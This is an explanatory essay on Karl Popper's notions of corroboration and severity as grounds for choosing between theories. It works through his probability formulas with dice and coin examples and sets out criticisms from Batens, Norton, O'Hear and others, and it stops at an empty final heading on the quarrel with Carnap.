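# Popper's corroboration and verisimilitude as grounds for choosing between theories

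## The problem of choosing between theories

The best-known claim of the philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) is that scientists can show a theory to be false but can never show it to be true, or even probable. A theory, or hypothesis, here means a statement or set of statements put forward for test. If Popper was right, it is unclear on what grounds anyone can rationally prefer one theory to another. He replied with the notions of corroboration, which is a theory's record in severe tests up to a given date, and verisimilitude, which is a theory's closeness to the whole truth. Both are part of his answer to an older problem about learning from experience.

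### Hume's problem and Popper's answer

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that no number of observed cases gives a reason for any conclusion about unobserved ones. The sun has risen every morning so far, but it is logically possible that it will not rise tomorrow. The past success of reasoning from past to future does not justify relying on it now, because that argument uses the same kind of reasoning and so assumes what is in dispute. Hume added that concluding only that the sun will probably rise does not help, because that conclusion rests on the same assumption. Philosophers call this the problem of induction, where induction means inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to the probability of a general law.

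Hume thought that people go on reasoning this way regardless, out of habit. In *The Problem of Induction*, Popper (1953) accepted Hume's logic but rejected his psychology. He described the problem as an apparent clash between three principles: that observation cannot justify a law, that scientists propose and use laws all the time, and that only observation and experiment may decide which laws scientists accept. He argued that the clash disappears once we treat acceptance as tentative. A million white swans do not entail the law that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it by ordinary deduction, without any principle of induction. Every law therefore always remains a conjecture, and the remaining question is which of several rival conjectures is better.

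### What a refutation rests on

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in Vienna in 1934), Popper calls a theory falsifiable if at least one possible basic statement contradicts it. A basic statement is a report that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, such as "there is a black swan on this lake now". "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is not falsifiable, since no event could contradict it.

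Basic statements are fallible too. Investigators can test any of them against further ones indefinitely, so they stop at statements that are easy to check and on which they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Karl Popper* notes that Popper compared this to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact under agreed rules but which a higher court may still overturn. Popper also held that scientists should count a theory as refuted only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, not just a few stray reports. So the asymmetry between proof and refutation is exact in logic but looser in practice. Anyone who accepts the report of the black swan must give up the law, but the report may be wrong.

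A test also draws on background knowledge, b, the assumptions that investigators take for granted while testing. To predict the position of Uranus from Newton's theory of gravity, an astronomer has to add the masses and positions of nearby bodies, and when the prediction fails, one of these added assumptions may be wrong. In the 1840s Uranus strayed from its calculated path. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on it, and observers then found Neptune close to where Le Verrier had predicted. Their explanation was legitimate because observers could check it with a telescope. Popper wanted rules of method that would bar scientists from saving a theory by inventing an assumption, or changing a definition, solely to escape refutation.

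### Why refutation leaves too many theories

Even if every refutation were beyond dispute, scientists would still have too many theories left to choose from. Popper illustrates this with a very large chessboard on which somebody places draughts pieces, always on squares that lie along a certain curve, while an onlooker tries to work out the curve. Each new piece rules out many curves, but infinitely many still fit the pieces on the board. The same is true of laws of nature. For example, the hypothesis that gravity follows the accepted law until the year 2100 and a different one afterwards agrees with every observation made so far.

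A theory that could hardly have failed also earns little credit for surviving tests. No astronomer will ever refute "planets move somehow", for example. Popper therefore asked whether a theory had failed and also how many ways it could have failed, which he measured with a special kind of probability.

The logical probability of a hypothesis h, written p(h), depends only on how much h leaves open, not on frequencies or personal beliefs. Three tosses of a coin have eight possible results. "The first toss lands heads" leaves four of them open, so its probability is 1/2, while "all three tosses land heads" leaves one open, so its probability is 1/8. A statement's content is how much it rules out. Popper measured it by 1 − p(h), which gives 1/2 for the first statement and 7/8 for the second. The evidence e consists of the accepted reports of test results, and p(e|h), which Popper wrote as p(e,h),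 is the probability of e if h is true. If h is "all three tosses land heads" and e is "the first toss landed heads", then p(e|h) is 1.

The same relation holds between scientific statements, such as "all planets move in closed curves" and "all planets move in ellipses". Every ellipse is a closed curve, so the ellipse law entails the closed-curve law, and any orbit that refuted the closed-curve law would also refute the ellipse law. The reverse does not hold, since a planet on an egg-shaped path would refute only the ellipse law. The ellipse law therefore rules out more and has more content. It cannot be more probable than the closed-curve law, because the closed-curve law is true whenever the ellipse law is.

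Evidence does not change this order. If the first toss lands heads, the probability that all three do rises from 1/8 to 1/4, but the probability of the modest statement rises to 1. Whatever we observe, a statement can never be more probable than something that follows from it. Popper concluded that scientists cannot be aiming for high probability, since they could get it by asserting almost nothing. He held that when they had to choose between probability and content, they chose content, provided that the theory had passed its tests.

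This argument is conclusive against choosing theories by probability alone. It has less force against someone who wants both probability and content and will trade some of one for some of the other. The comparison is also clear-cut only when one statement entails the other, and neither "all planets move in circles" nor "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" entails the other. Popper conceded that any scale that assigned a number to every statement would be partly arbitrary.

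### Why Popper gave laws zero probability

Popper went further and claimed that in an infinite universe every universal law has a logical probability of exactly zero. His main argument treats a law as an endless conjunction. "All swans are white" means that this region of space and time contains no non-white swan, nor does the next, and so on. Suppose that each of these statements has a probability of 0.99 and that they are independent. The probability that the first thousand are all true is then 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. As the number of regions grows without limit, the probability approaches zero, as it would for any starting value below 1. Favourable evidence e cannot raise the probability of a law h above zero, because p(h|e) is the probability of h and e together divided by the probability of e, and the numerator is zero.

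The argument depends mainly on the assumption of independence. Popper defended it by arguing that anyone who denies it supposes some connection between separate things, and that logic alone cannot supply such a connection. He also had an argument that does not assume independence. Suppose that in a sample of n things, every possible proportion with a given property, from none to all, is equally likely. The probability that all n have it is then 1/(n + 1), which also shrinks to zero as n grows. On this second assumption, a person who has seen a thousand white swans and no others should give the next swan a probability of 1001/1002 of being white, while the law that all swans are white still has a probability of zero. Rudolf Carnap, the leading developer of inductive logic and Popper's chief opponent on this subject, accepted a similar combination of a highly probable next case and a law with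 zero probability.

The rules of probability don't require anyone to start from either assumption. A person may give the law that all swans are white an initial probability of 1/10 and give the other 9/10 to the supposition that swans' colours are as random as tosses of a fair coin. Ten white swans in a row then raise the law's probability to about 99 per cent. Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had proposed something similar but more systematic in 1921, ranking the possible laws from simplest to most complex and giving each a smaller probability than the one before. Popper objected that such a ranking contradicts the rules of probability. By Jeffreys and Wrinch's measure, a law with fewer adjustable constants is simpler, so the law that planets move in circles would rank ahead of the law that they move in ellipses. But a circle is a special ellipse, so the circle law entails the ellipse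 law and cannot be more probable.

The objection succeeds against the ranking as Popper described it, but a defender can avoid it by comparing circles with ellipses that are not circles, since neither law entails the other. The claim of zero probability is therefore best read as a consequence of Popper's view of what we can learn about a law from logic alone, not as a theorem about probability. The claim also creates a problem for him, because if every law has probability zero, every law has content 1, and the measure no longer separates bold laws from cautious ones. His more modest result, that when one theory entails another the one with more content is never the more probable, does not depend on the claim.

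Some of Popper's opponents replied that if laws had zero probability, nobody could learn from experience. He answered that a theory's degree of corroboration can rise with each new test while its probability stays at zero. How far that answer holds depends on what the degree of corroboration measures.

### Preferring a theory and acting on it

People choose between theories for different reasons. A theorist wants a candidate for the truth, and Popper advised theorists to look for theories with high content that have so far withstood severe criticism. Preferring a theory on these grounds is theoretical preference. A theorist can also decline to choose, and may lose interest on learning that no method can certify a theory as true. An engineer or a doctor has to choose, because doing nothing also has consequences, and every course of action presupposes some expectations about the world. Preferring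 a theory as a basis for action is pragmatic preference.

Popper held that people should *rely* on no theory, since nobody has shown any theory to be reliable, but that they should *prefer* the best-tested one when they act. He admitted that this gives them no good reason to expect success. Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, argues that the advice about action is inconsistent with Popper's own solution to the problem of induction, and the philosopher Wesley Salmon had earlier raised a related challenge. It is hard to see why a theory's record in past tests should guide anyone's next decision unless that record is evidence of how the theory will perform in the future.

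### Newton's theory and Einstein's

The history of theories of gravity shows why Popper needed more than refutation. Kepler's laws describe each planet as moving in an ellipse around the Sun. Newton's theory implies that the planets also pull on one another and so depart slightly from their ellipses, and astronomers observed such departures. But Newton's theory also failed. Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than astronomers can derive from it. Le Verrier, who had successfully predicted Neptune, proposed another unseen planet near the Sun to explain the difference, but astronomers never found one. Einstein's theory of 1915 yields the right figure. It also implies that starlight passing close to the Sun bends about twice as much as Newton's assumptions imply, and the astronomer Arthur Eddington's expeditions reported the larger bending at the eclipse of 1919.

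Popper said that Kepler's and Newton's theories are certainly false, if we accept the counterexamples, while Einstein's may be true or false. This gives the theorist a reason to prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's, but no reason to prefer Newton's to Kepler's, or to the guess that planets move in squares, since all of these are false and refutation does not come in degrees. Yet hardly any physicist would consider them equally good. Popper called Newton's mechanics "a staggeringly good approximation to the truth", and engineers still use it for bridges and most spacecraft.

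Past successes do not settle the choice on their own either. Popper pointed out that all the known evidence for Newton's theory also supports Einstein's, although the two contradict each other about strong gravity and fast-moving bodies. He intended degree of corroboration to show which theory has so far stood up best to severe tests, and verisimilitude to show which is nearer to the truth, even when both are false.

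## Corroboration as a report on tests passed

Popper introduced corroboration in the last chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. To appraise a theory's corroboration, an investigator asks whether any accepted test report contradicts the theory, how testable the theory is, and how severe its tests have been.

### A relation between a theory and a set of reports

Popper considered the objection that appraising a theory's corroboration brings induction back, as he had argued that appraising its probability does. Suppose a physicist says that Schrödinger's 1926 wave mechanics is highly probable today. If that claim goes beyond the evidence, it is itself a hypothesis, so the physicist has to state how probable it is, and so on without end.

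Popper argued that an appraisal of corroboration avoids this regress because it follows logically from the theory and the accepted basic statements, and so is not a hypothesis about the world. It is plausible that logic can settle whether those statements contradict the theory, but less obvious that logic alone can settle how severe a test was. The dispute over repeated tests depends on that second question.

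Corroboration is relative to a set of accepted reports, so it has to be dated, whereas truth does not. When physicists decide that a statement they accepted last year is false, they conclude that it was false last year too. But a theory's corroboration can differ between last year and today, and both appraisals can be correct. In ordinary speech, people may call a theory hardly corroborated so far, but not hardly true so far. Popper therefore rejected some pragmatist philosophers' proposal to define truth as success.

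### What raises and lowers corroboration

Consistency with the evidence is not enough to corroborate a theory, since countless rivals are consistent with it too. A stricter rule would require the theory, together with some accepted reports, to entail others. For example, "all crows are black" and "there is a crow in this tree" together entail "the crow in this tree is black".

Popper had no serious objection to this rule, but he thought it insufficient, and he later added that the reports must come from sincere attempts to refute the theory. Without that condition, favourable cases are too easy to find. A field with no crows agrees with a law about the colour of crows, because it contains no crow of the wrong colour, but looking at the field does not test the law.

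Counting cases does not measure corroboration either. Popper compared "all crows are black" with the hypothesis that the electron's charge has the value that the physicist Robert Millikan determined from the motion of oil drops in an electric field. People have presumably seen black crows many more times than physicists have measured the charge, but Popper judged Millikan's hypothesis to be better corroborated. It specifies a single number, so almost any error in it would show up in a careful measurement.

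Physicists later found that the electron's charge is about 0.6 per cent larger than Millikan's value, well outside his stated margin of error. He had used an inaccurate figure for the viscosity of air. On Popper's account, this discovery does not make the earlier appraisal wrong, because that appraisal described how the hypothesis had fared in the tests accepted by then.

Many people who reject the rest of Popper's philosophy are drawn to the idea that only severe tests count. Mayo (2006), who has her own account of severity, notes that scientists and philosophers widely endorse something like this idea but have found it very hard to say what surviving serious criticism requires.

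A theory's testability limits how severe its tests can be, so a more testable theory can earn more corroboration. The ellipse law, for example, can earn more than the closed-curve law. Popper used the same point to explain why fortune-tellers earn no credit. Their prophecies are so vague that they would probably come true whatever happened. But testability sets only an upper limit, because a highly testable theory may have undergone few tests or failed them.

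This rule conflicted with the theory of inductive probability that the economist John Maynard Keynes had published in 1921. Keynes gave a higher probability to less general hypotheses, and he wanted their favourable cases to be as varied as possible. Popper replied that these two demands usually conflict, because only a very general theory has cases in widely different fields. Keynes also held that it makes no difference whether a scientist proposes a hypothesis before or after observing the cases that agree with it. Popper answered that if successful predictions add nothing, it is hard to see why anyone should construct theories instead of staying with the observations.

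John Norton's position in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* is closer to Keynes's. He argues that someone who asks about the standing of evolutionary theory wants to see the evidence for it, and that the order in which biologists proposed ideas and collected evidence does not matter. This is a strong objection to the demand for *sincere* attempts at refutation, because investigators' motives are not part of a logical relation between a theory and a set of reports. It has less force against severity itself, which Popper later explained in terms of background knowledge instead of motives.

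An accepted refutation is generally final, so a later appraisal can replace a positive degree of corroboration with a negative one, but not the other way round. A new theory similar to the refuted one can still receive a positive degree. For example, Newton's particle theory of light failed, but Einstein's similar photon theory did well.

Popper's rule forbids scientists to restore a theory after accepting a refutation, but it gives them little help in deciding whether to accept one, which is often the hard part. In 1925 the physicist Dayton Miller reported that he had detected the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light waves. His result contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein agreed that the theory would have to go if others confirmed the result, but he gave technical reasons for doubting it and said he would happily bet against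 it. Popper praised this as readiness to accept a refutation, while Norton considers the concession rather empty, because Einstein was sure that Miller was wrong.

Popper held that a theory's degree of corroboration can also fall without the theory failing any test. This happens when a more testable theory replaces it and contains it, or a close approximation to it, as Newton's theory did with Kepler's laws. The rule makes sense only if corroboration ranks competing theories. A new rival changes neither the older theory nor the accepted reports, so a relation between those two would stay the same.

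### From rough comparison to the 1972 definition

In 1934 Popper denied that anyone could calculate a degree of corroboration. He thought scientists could speak only roughly, of positive and negative degrees, and could not always say which of two theories was better corroborated. Corroboration depends on testability, and some pairs of theories cannot be ranked by testability.

He later added that he had not really believed in numerical logical probabilities when he wrote the book. He had therefore wavered between two measures of how far a theory could be corroborated, 1 − p(h) and 1/p(h). For a theory with a logical probability of 1/8, the first gives 7/8 and the second gives 8. By 1959 he thought a definition was possible that would allow a comparison of Newton's theory with Einstein's, and he proposed a formula. Even then he doubted the numbers would ever matter much in practice.

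In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper returns to a verbal definition. He describes a theory's degree of corroboration as a concise report on the state of its critical discussion at a certain time. The report covers how well the theory solves its problems, how testable it is, how severe its tests were and how well it stood up to them.

He adds that corroboration is essentially comparative. In general, a scientist can say only that one theory is more or less corroborated than a competitor, in light of the discussion up to that date. This removes the oddity about Kepler's laws, because their rank changed when Newton published his theory even though their record of passed and failed tests stayed the same.

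Popper also insisted that a report of corroboration covers only the past. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, quotes him as saying that he regarded corroboration "merely as a critical report on the quality of past performance".

### Whether repeated tests count for less

Scientists eventually stop repeating a successful experiment. They treat the first few successes as important and later ones as nearly worthless, unless these come from a new kind of experiment. Popper accepted this practice, and his account of corroboration depends on it. If every repetition counted as much as the first, a theory could outrank its rivals by passing one easily repeated test many times.

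Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, explained why scientists give less weight to repeated tests. They look for counterexamples where their background knowledge gives them most reason to expect them. When the theory passes, the result becomes part of that background knowledge. After many passes there may be no place left where a counterexample seems likely, so further tests of the same kind are less severe. He called this "a law of diminishing returns from repeated tests" and said that inductivists had found the practice difficult to explain.

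The philosopher Anthony O'Hear and others have objected that this explanation uses induction. Suppose a physicist heats nine copper bars to test whether copper expands when heated, and all nine expand. The nine reports enter background knowledge, but by Hume's argument they give no reason to expect any particular result from a tenth bar.

The two assumptions Popper used to argue that laws have zero probability make the difficulty exact. Suppose that before any test a bar is as likely to expand as not. If the bars are independent, the tenth still has a 1/2 probability of expanding, so the tenth test is as severe as the first. If instead every proportion of expanding bars is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next bar expands rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success, 3/4 after two and 10/11 after nine. The chance of a counterexample therefore falls from 1/2 on the first test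 to 1/11 on the tenth.

The second assumption implies that repeating a test adds less and less, but only by treating past successes as a reason to expect more of them, which is the inference Popper rejected. It also lets an inductivist easily explain the practice. Adolf Grünbaum therefore asked, in *Popper vs Inductivism* (1978), how far, if at all, Popper's own method entitles him to say that repetitions add little.

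Alan Musgrave, a philosopher sympathetic to Popper, suggested a repair in 1975. After a few successes, scientists add a low-level generalisation, such as "copper bars expand when heated", to their background knowledge, along with the separate reports. The expansion of the tenth bar then follows deductively from background knowledge, so the test is no longer severe. The generalisation needs no inductive justification, because nobody claims that it is justified. Popper had already said that scientists accept background knowledge only tentatively, and do not regard it as established or even as probable. The repair also fits his system, which already requires the same kind of step from a few results to a general statement, because scientists must accept that an effect is reproducible before they count a theory as refuted.

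Musgrave's repair explains why scientists stop repeating a test, but severity stays at its original level until they adopt the generalisation and then drops to zero, rather than shrinking gradually as Popper described. The repair also does not settle when they should adopt the generalisation. If they may do so at any time, they could do it before the first test and make that test worthless too. If they should wait for several successes, a critic will ask what the successes contribute, if not a reason to believe the generalisation. A defender can answer that repetitions guard against a mistake in the first result, such as a faulty gauge. That justifies a few repetitions, but it still assumes that a fault would probably not affect them all.

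Other defenders make a similar move in reply to a more general objection. O'Hear wrote in 1989 that getting from a theory's past performance to its future performance requires "something like an inductive jump". *O'Hear on Popper and induction* (2010), a post on a critical rationalist website, answers that the jump is conjectural, and the essay *Criticism of Karl Popper* treats it as a higher-order rule with the same logical status as any scientific theory. These replies drop the claim that past results justify the expectation, but they give no reason to prefer it to the conjecture that the tenth bar will behave differently, which has the same logical status.

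David Miller, a former assistant of Popper's, is more radical. He denies that there are ever good reasons for thinking a theory true or probable, and sees tests purely as a way to find errors. On this view a theory gains no credit by passing a test, so the question of diminishing returns from repeated tests does not arise. Scientists who stop repeating an experiment are guessing that it will not expose any further error, and they can withdraw the guess if someone criticises it. This answer avoids induction and is the more consistent of the two. But it gives up the idea that a theory gains standing with each new severe test, which is what Popper wanted degrees of corroboration to express. It therefore does not help anyone choose between two unrefuted theories when one has been thoroughly tested and the other hardly at all.

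Norton extends the objection to the first test. Popper counted a prediction as risky if, without the new theory, scientists would have expected a different result. Norton replies that a judgement about what they should have expected is itself a rational prediction and so needs induction.

This goes too far in cases like the eclipse of 1919. An astronomer could deduce the smaller bending of starlight from Newton's assumptions without thinking Newton's theory probable. The test was severe because two definite predictions conflicted. The copper bars are different, because no established rival predicts that the tenth bar will fail to expand. Even in the eclipse case, Norton could ask why Newton's theory should set the expectation when any number of invented theories would give other figures. Popper would naturally answer that Newton's was the best-corroborated theory available, but then each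 judgement of severity depends on earlier judgements of corroboration.

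## Popper's formula for degree of corroboration

The severity of a test depends on how strongly investigators should have expected its result without the theory. Between 1954 and 1958 Popper published three notes in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* that express this expectation as a probability, p(e), and use it to define a degree of corroboration. He reprinted them as an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He wanted to show that a theory's record in tests can be measured numerically, and that no such measure can be a probability.

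### Why corroboration is not a probability

Many inductive logicians took the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis to be p(h|e), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Popper's main counterexample is a single throw of a fair die. The information that an even number will turn up raises the probability of "six" from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers that of "not six" from 5/6 to 2/3. It therefore supports "six" and undermines "not six", yet "not six" is still twice as probable.

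If degree of support were probability, we would have to say that the information supports "six", does not support "not six", and supports "six" to a lower degree than "not six". Popper compared this to saying that one thing is warm, a second is not, and the second is warmer than the first. His argument assumes only that evidence supports a hypothesis exactly when it makes the hypothesis more probable, and that nothing that lacks a property can have it to a higher degree than something that has it.

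The example works because p(h|e) depends heavily on how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. "Six or not six" has a probability of 1 on any evidence, but no throw of the die supports it.

Another of Popper's examples shows that support does not obey the rule that a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. Suppose a counter is equally likely to be blue, green, red or yellow, and the evidence is that it is blue or yellow. The probability of "blue or green" stays at 1/2, as does that of "blue or red". Together these hypotheses amount to "blue", whose probability doubles from 1/4 to 1/2. The evidence therefore supports the conjunction but neither of its parts.

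The same example shows that evidence for a hypothesis need not be evidence for what follows from it, since "blue" entails "blue or green". In *Confirmation and Relevance*, Salmon credits Carnap with establishing this and considers it easy to miss if we rely on intuition. So a physicist who has found support for a theory has not necessarily found support for each of its predictions.

### From explanatory power to corroboration

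When none of the probabilities is zero, p(h|e) is greater than p(h) if and only if p(e|h) is greater than p(e). Popper built his measure on the second comparison because he held that universal laws have a probability of zero both before and after any evidence, so the first comparison can never favour a law. If a law h entails a result e, p(e|h) is 1, so by the second comparison e supports h as long as p(e) is below 1.

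To use this idea, Popper had to change the probability calculus. The usual definition of p(e|h) divides the probability of h and e together by the probability of h, which gives 0/0 for a law with zero probability. In 1955 he published axioms that take conditional probability as basic, so that p(e|h) has a definite value even when h has zero probability.

He then defined the explanatory power of a hypothesis, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true:

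E(h,e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e|h) + p(e)]

Dividing by the sum keeps the value between −1 and +1. For the hypothesis "six" and the information "even", p(e|h) is 1 and p(e) is 1/2, so E is 1/3. For "not six", p(e|h) is 2/5, because two of the other five numbers are even, and E is −1/9.

Popper did not think E could serve as the degree of corroboration. He wanted a hypothesis that the evidence has established to score exactly its content, 1 − p(h), which is 5/6 for "six", but E gives 5/7. E also ignores idle additions. "Six will turn up and it will rain tomorrow" entails an even number just as "six will turn up" does, so both have the same explanatory power. To correct both faults, he multiplied E by a further factor:

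C(h,e) = E(h,e) × [1 + p(h)p(h|e)]

This gives 19/54, or about 0.35, for "six" and about −0.17 for "not six". Later in 1954 he published a simpler version that meets the same requirements:

C(h,e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e|h) − p(h and e) + p(e)]

For "six", the top line is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2, and the bottom line is 1 − 1/6 + 1/2, or 4/3, so C is 3/8. For "not six", the top line is 2/5 − 1/2, or −1/10. "Not six" and "even" are both true if a two or a four turns up, which has a probability of 1/3, so the bottom line is 2/5 − 1/3 + 1/2, or 17/30, and C is −3/17. The table shows the results of the simpler version for several hypotheses, given that the number is even and assuming that rain has a probability of 1/2 and does not depend on the die.

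| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability after | Degree of corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| Six, and rain tomorrow | 1/12 | 1/6 | 6/17 |
| Not six | 5/6 | 2/3 | −3/17 |
| Even | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Odd | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Six or not six | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The conditions behind the formula

Popper listed nine conditions that he wanted a measure of corroboration to meet. He thought that these conditions, and the fact that one measure could meet them all, might matter, but he considered the exact formula unimportant.

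Under conditions (i), (ii) and (v), the degree of corroboration is positive if the evidence supports the hypothesis, zero if it is irrelevant and negative if it undermines the hypothesis. It is −1, the lowest possible value, if the evidence contradicts the hypothesis. A hypothesis gets its highest possible value when it is itself the evidence.

Under conditions (iii) and (iv), that highest value is 1 − p(h), the content of the hypothesis, and a hypothesis reaches it whenever the evidence entails that hypothesis. A hypothesis that rules out little therefore cannot be highly corroborated, and a logical truth cannot be corroborated at all. Popper summed this up by saying that a hypothesis is confirmable to the same degree that it is testable.

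Under condition (vi), if the same evidence supports several hypotheses with very high content, the one that explains more of the evidence is better corroborated. Popper applied this to Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity. Einstein's explains more of the present evidence, so it has the higher degree of corroboration, even if both theories have zero probability. Under condition (vii), hypotheses with equal content below the maximum rank in corroboration by their probabilities given the evidence.

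Condition (viii) covers a hypothesis that entails the evidence. Such evidence never counts against the hypothesis, and the more it rules out, the more it counts in favour. "Six" scores 1/10 on the information that the number is not a two, 3/8 on the information that it is even, and 4/7 on the information that it is greater than four. Part (c) adds that if several hypotheses entail the same evidence, those that were more probable beforehand receive higher degrees of corroboration. Popper wanted this rule so that idle additions like the rain would lower a hypothesis's score. But the rule also favours the more cautious of two theories that entail the same evidence, which is awkward for Popper because he recommends bold theories.

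Adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis also lowers its corroboration only slightly. When the rain is added to "six", the value falls from 0.375 to 0.353. Vincent (1963), in *Corroboration and Probability*, doubts that evidence which follows from one part of a conjunction always supports the whole, regardless of the other parts. By Popper's measure it always does, to some degree, unless the evidence was already certain.

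Condition (ix) is the reverse of (viii) and covers evidence that follows from the negation of a hypothesis, as "even" follows from "six", the negation of "not six". Such evidence never supports the hypothesis, and it counts against it more strongly the less probable the evidence was. "Not six" scores −3/17 on "even" but −4/11 on the less probable "greater than four". The same evidence counts less against a hypothesis that was more probable beforehand.

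The requirement that corroboration not exceed 1 − p(h) is the most disputed of these. If the die shows a two, "not six" is certainly true, but its degree of corroboration is only 1/6. If we know only that the number is even, "six" has a degree of 3/8, although it is probably false. In *Some proposals for the solution of the Carnap-Popper discussion on 'inductive logic'*, Batens calls it unacceptable that a hypothesis that is merely supported should rank above a verified but less general one.

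Popper could reply that C does not measure certainty, and that "not six" scores low because it has little content. But then C combines a hypothesis's evidential support with its content, and does so unevenly. Every hypothesis scores zero before any test, whatever its content, but once the evidence has established a hypothesis, its content alone determines the score. Batens concluded that C neither measures support alone nor shows how far a hypothesis deserves acceptance, and he proposed a measure of support without the ceiling.

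### A law that passes n tests

Popper calculated a degree of corroboration directly for one simple kind of law. Let h be "all copper bars expand when heated" and let e be the report that a physicist heated n bars and all expanded. The law entails the report, so p(e|h) is 1. If the law has probability zero, the probability of h and e together is also zero, so C equals E.

That leaves p(e). Popper took all proportions of expanding bars to be equally likely, as in his second argument that laws have zero probability, so p(e) is 1/(n + 1), and

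C(h,e) = [1 − 1/(n + 1)] / [1 + 1/(n + 1)] = n/(n + 2)

The degree of corroboration is 1/3 after one successful test, 1/2 after two, 0.83 after ten and 0.98 after a hundred. It approaches 1 without reaching it. The result resembles Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next bar a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of expanding, or 0.92 after ten successes. Popper thought Laplace's rule was mistaken here, and suggested that people found it convincing because they confused probability with corroboration.

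The figures depend on the assumption about p(e). If each bar independently has a probability of 1/2 of expanding, p(e) for ten successes is 1/1,024 and C is 0.998 instead of 0.83. Popper defended his assumption as the simplest one that makes more precise reports less probable, and he restricted it to reports about samples. Batens answered that logic does not require any such choice, and that Popper's assumption partly coincides with a distribution Carnap used in his inductive logic.

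Batens also argued that C gives acceptable results only if the initial probabilities already favour some patterns over others. Suppose observers have examined a hundred things and all of them had a certain property. One hypothesis is that everything has the property, and another is that only the first hundred things do. Both entail the evidence. If every complete description of the world is equally probable, they also have the same initial probability, so they receive the same degree of corroboration. Popper might exclude the second hypothesis by a rule of method, but Batens pointed out that such a rule does not follow from deductive logic.

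Popper warned that the calculation is very crude for scientific theories, which rarely have the form "everything of this kind has that property". He also argued that logic alone cannot supply numerical probabilities for measurable quantities. For example, suppose we know only that a square's side is at most two metres. The probability that the side is under one metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/4 if all areas are. Because C is calculated from p, any such arbitrariness in p also affects C.

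### Statistical hypotheses

Popper considered statistical hypotheses the best case for giving degrees of corroboration actual numbers, and he also used them to argue further against measuring support by probability. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 500,000 of a million tosses, give or take 20. The probability of heads on some future toss was 1/2 before these tosses and is still 1/2 afterwards. If probability measures how rational a belief is in the light of the evidence, the million tosses have not changed how rational it is to expect heads.

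Popper's solution was to apply the evidence to the hypothesis that the coin's chance of landing heads is 1/2. For a report that the proportion of heads lies within a distance δ of some value, he set p(e) at 2δ, the width of the interval. If a million tosses give a proportion within 0.00135 of 1/2, p(e|h) is 0.993, p(e) is 0.0027 and C is 0.995. If a hundred tosses give a proportion within 0.135 of 1/2, p(e|h) is again 0.993, but p(e) is 0.27 and C is only 0.57. (Popper printed 0.76 for the second case, which does not agree with his rule.) C therefore reflects the amount of evidence when p(e|h) alone does not.

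This shows that the probability of heads on the next toss is a poor measure of how much we know about a coin, but it does not refute the view that probability is rational belief. People who hold that view can spread their belief over the coin's possible chances of landing heads. The million tosses then concentrate almost all of that belief close to 1/2, even though the probability of heads on the next toss stays the same.

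C also depends on how the investigator summarises the evidence. Popper noted that a complete record of the tosses, in order, is useless for testing whether a coin is fair, because a fair coin makes every sequence of a given length equally probable. The investigator has to extract a statistical summary, and Batens objected that logic does not determine which one. Suppose 520 of 1,000 tosses land heads. The investigator can truthfully report that the proportion of heads is within 0.04 of 0.52, or that it is within 0.04 of 0.50. On the first summary, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 0.52 scores 0.85 and the hypothesis that the coin is fair scores 0.84. On the second, the scores are reversed. Reporting the exact count would give the 0.52 hypothesis the higher score, but each hypothesis's score would then depend on the probability assigned beforehand to each possible count.

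### The severity formula

In an addendum to *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper used the same method to measure the severity of a test, this time including background knowledge, b. If h and b together entail the result e, the test is more severe the less probable e is on the background knowledge alone:

S(e,b) = [1 − p(e|b)] / [1 + p(e|b)]

If h makes the result only probable, p(e|h,b), the probability of e given both h and b, replaces each 1:

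S(e,h,b) = [p(e|h,b) − p(e|b)] / [p(e|h,b) + p(e|b)]

This is the earlier formula for E with background knowledge added, and Popper defined explanatory power as equal to severity. He also gave a simpler alternative, the ratio p(e|h,b)/p(e|b), which ranks all tests in the same order. For example, if a predicted result has a probability of 1/10 given the background knowledge, the first measure is 0.82 and the ratio is 10.

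The formula also lets us calculate the limit that a theory's testability sets on the severity of its tests. If h and b together entail a result, that result is at least as probable on b as h is. "Six" has a probability of 1/6, so any result it entails has a probability of at least 1/6, and the severity of the test cannot exceed 5/7. A theory with a lower probability has a higher limit.

The dispute over repeated tests depends on the term p(e|b). For the copper bars, severity falls from 1/3 on the first test to 1/21 on the tenth if all proportions were equally likely at the start, and stays at 1/3 if the bars are independent. The formula does not help investigators choose between these assumptions.

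### What the formula cannot express

Popper counts C(h,e) as a degree of corroboration only if e reports the results of sincere attempts to refute h, using the most severe tests that investigators could design. This condition does not apply to E, because a hypothesis can explain a fact that nobody collected as a test.

In a footnote to the first note, Popper tried to get closer to this idea with a more complicated formula that gave extra credit for new crucial experiments. He later preferred to separate the formula from its application, and accepted that no formula could express sincerity. He compared this with the inductivists' rule that e must include all the available evidence, which their formulas also leave out.

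The comparison is fair, but the proviso conflicts with Popper's view that appraisals of corroboration follow from logic alone, because whether an attempt at refutation was sincere is a historical question.

Popper also used the proviso to answer a friendly critic who might congratulate him on solving the problem of induction with a formula. He replied that eliminating theories still leaves infinitely many rivals. He said scientists should tentatively keep the surviving theory that they can test most severely, and only as the one most worth criticising further. In 1972 he added that the best theory in this sense need not be the best-tested one. C therefore does not by itself rank theories by merit, even for a theorist.

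### The quarrel with Carnap

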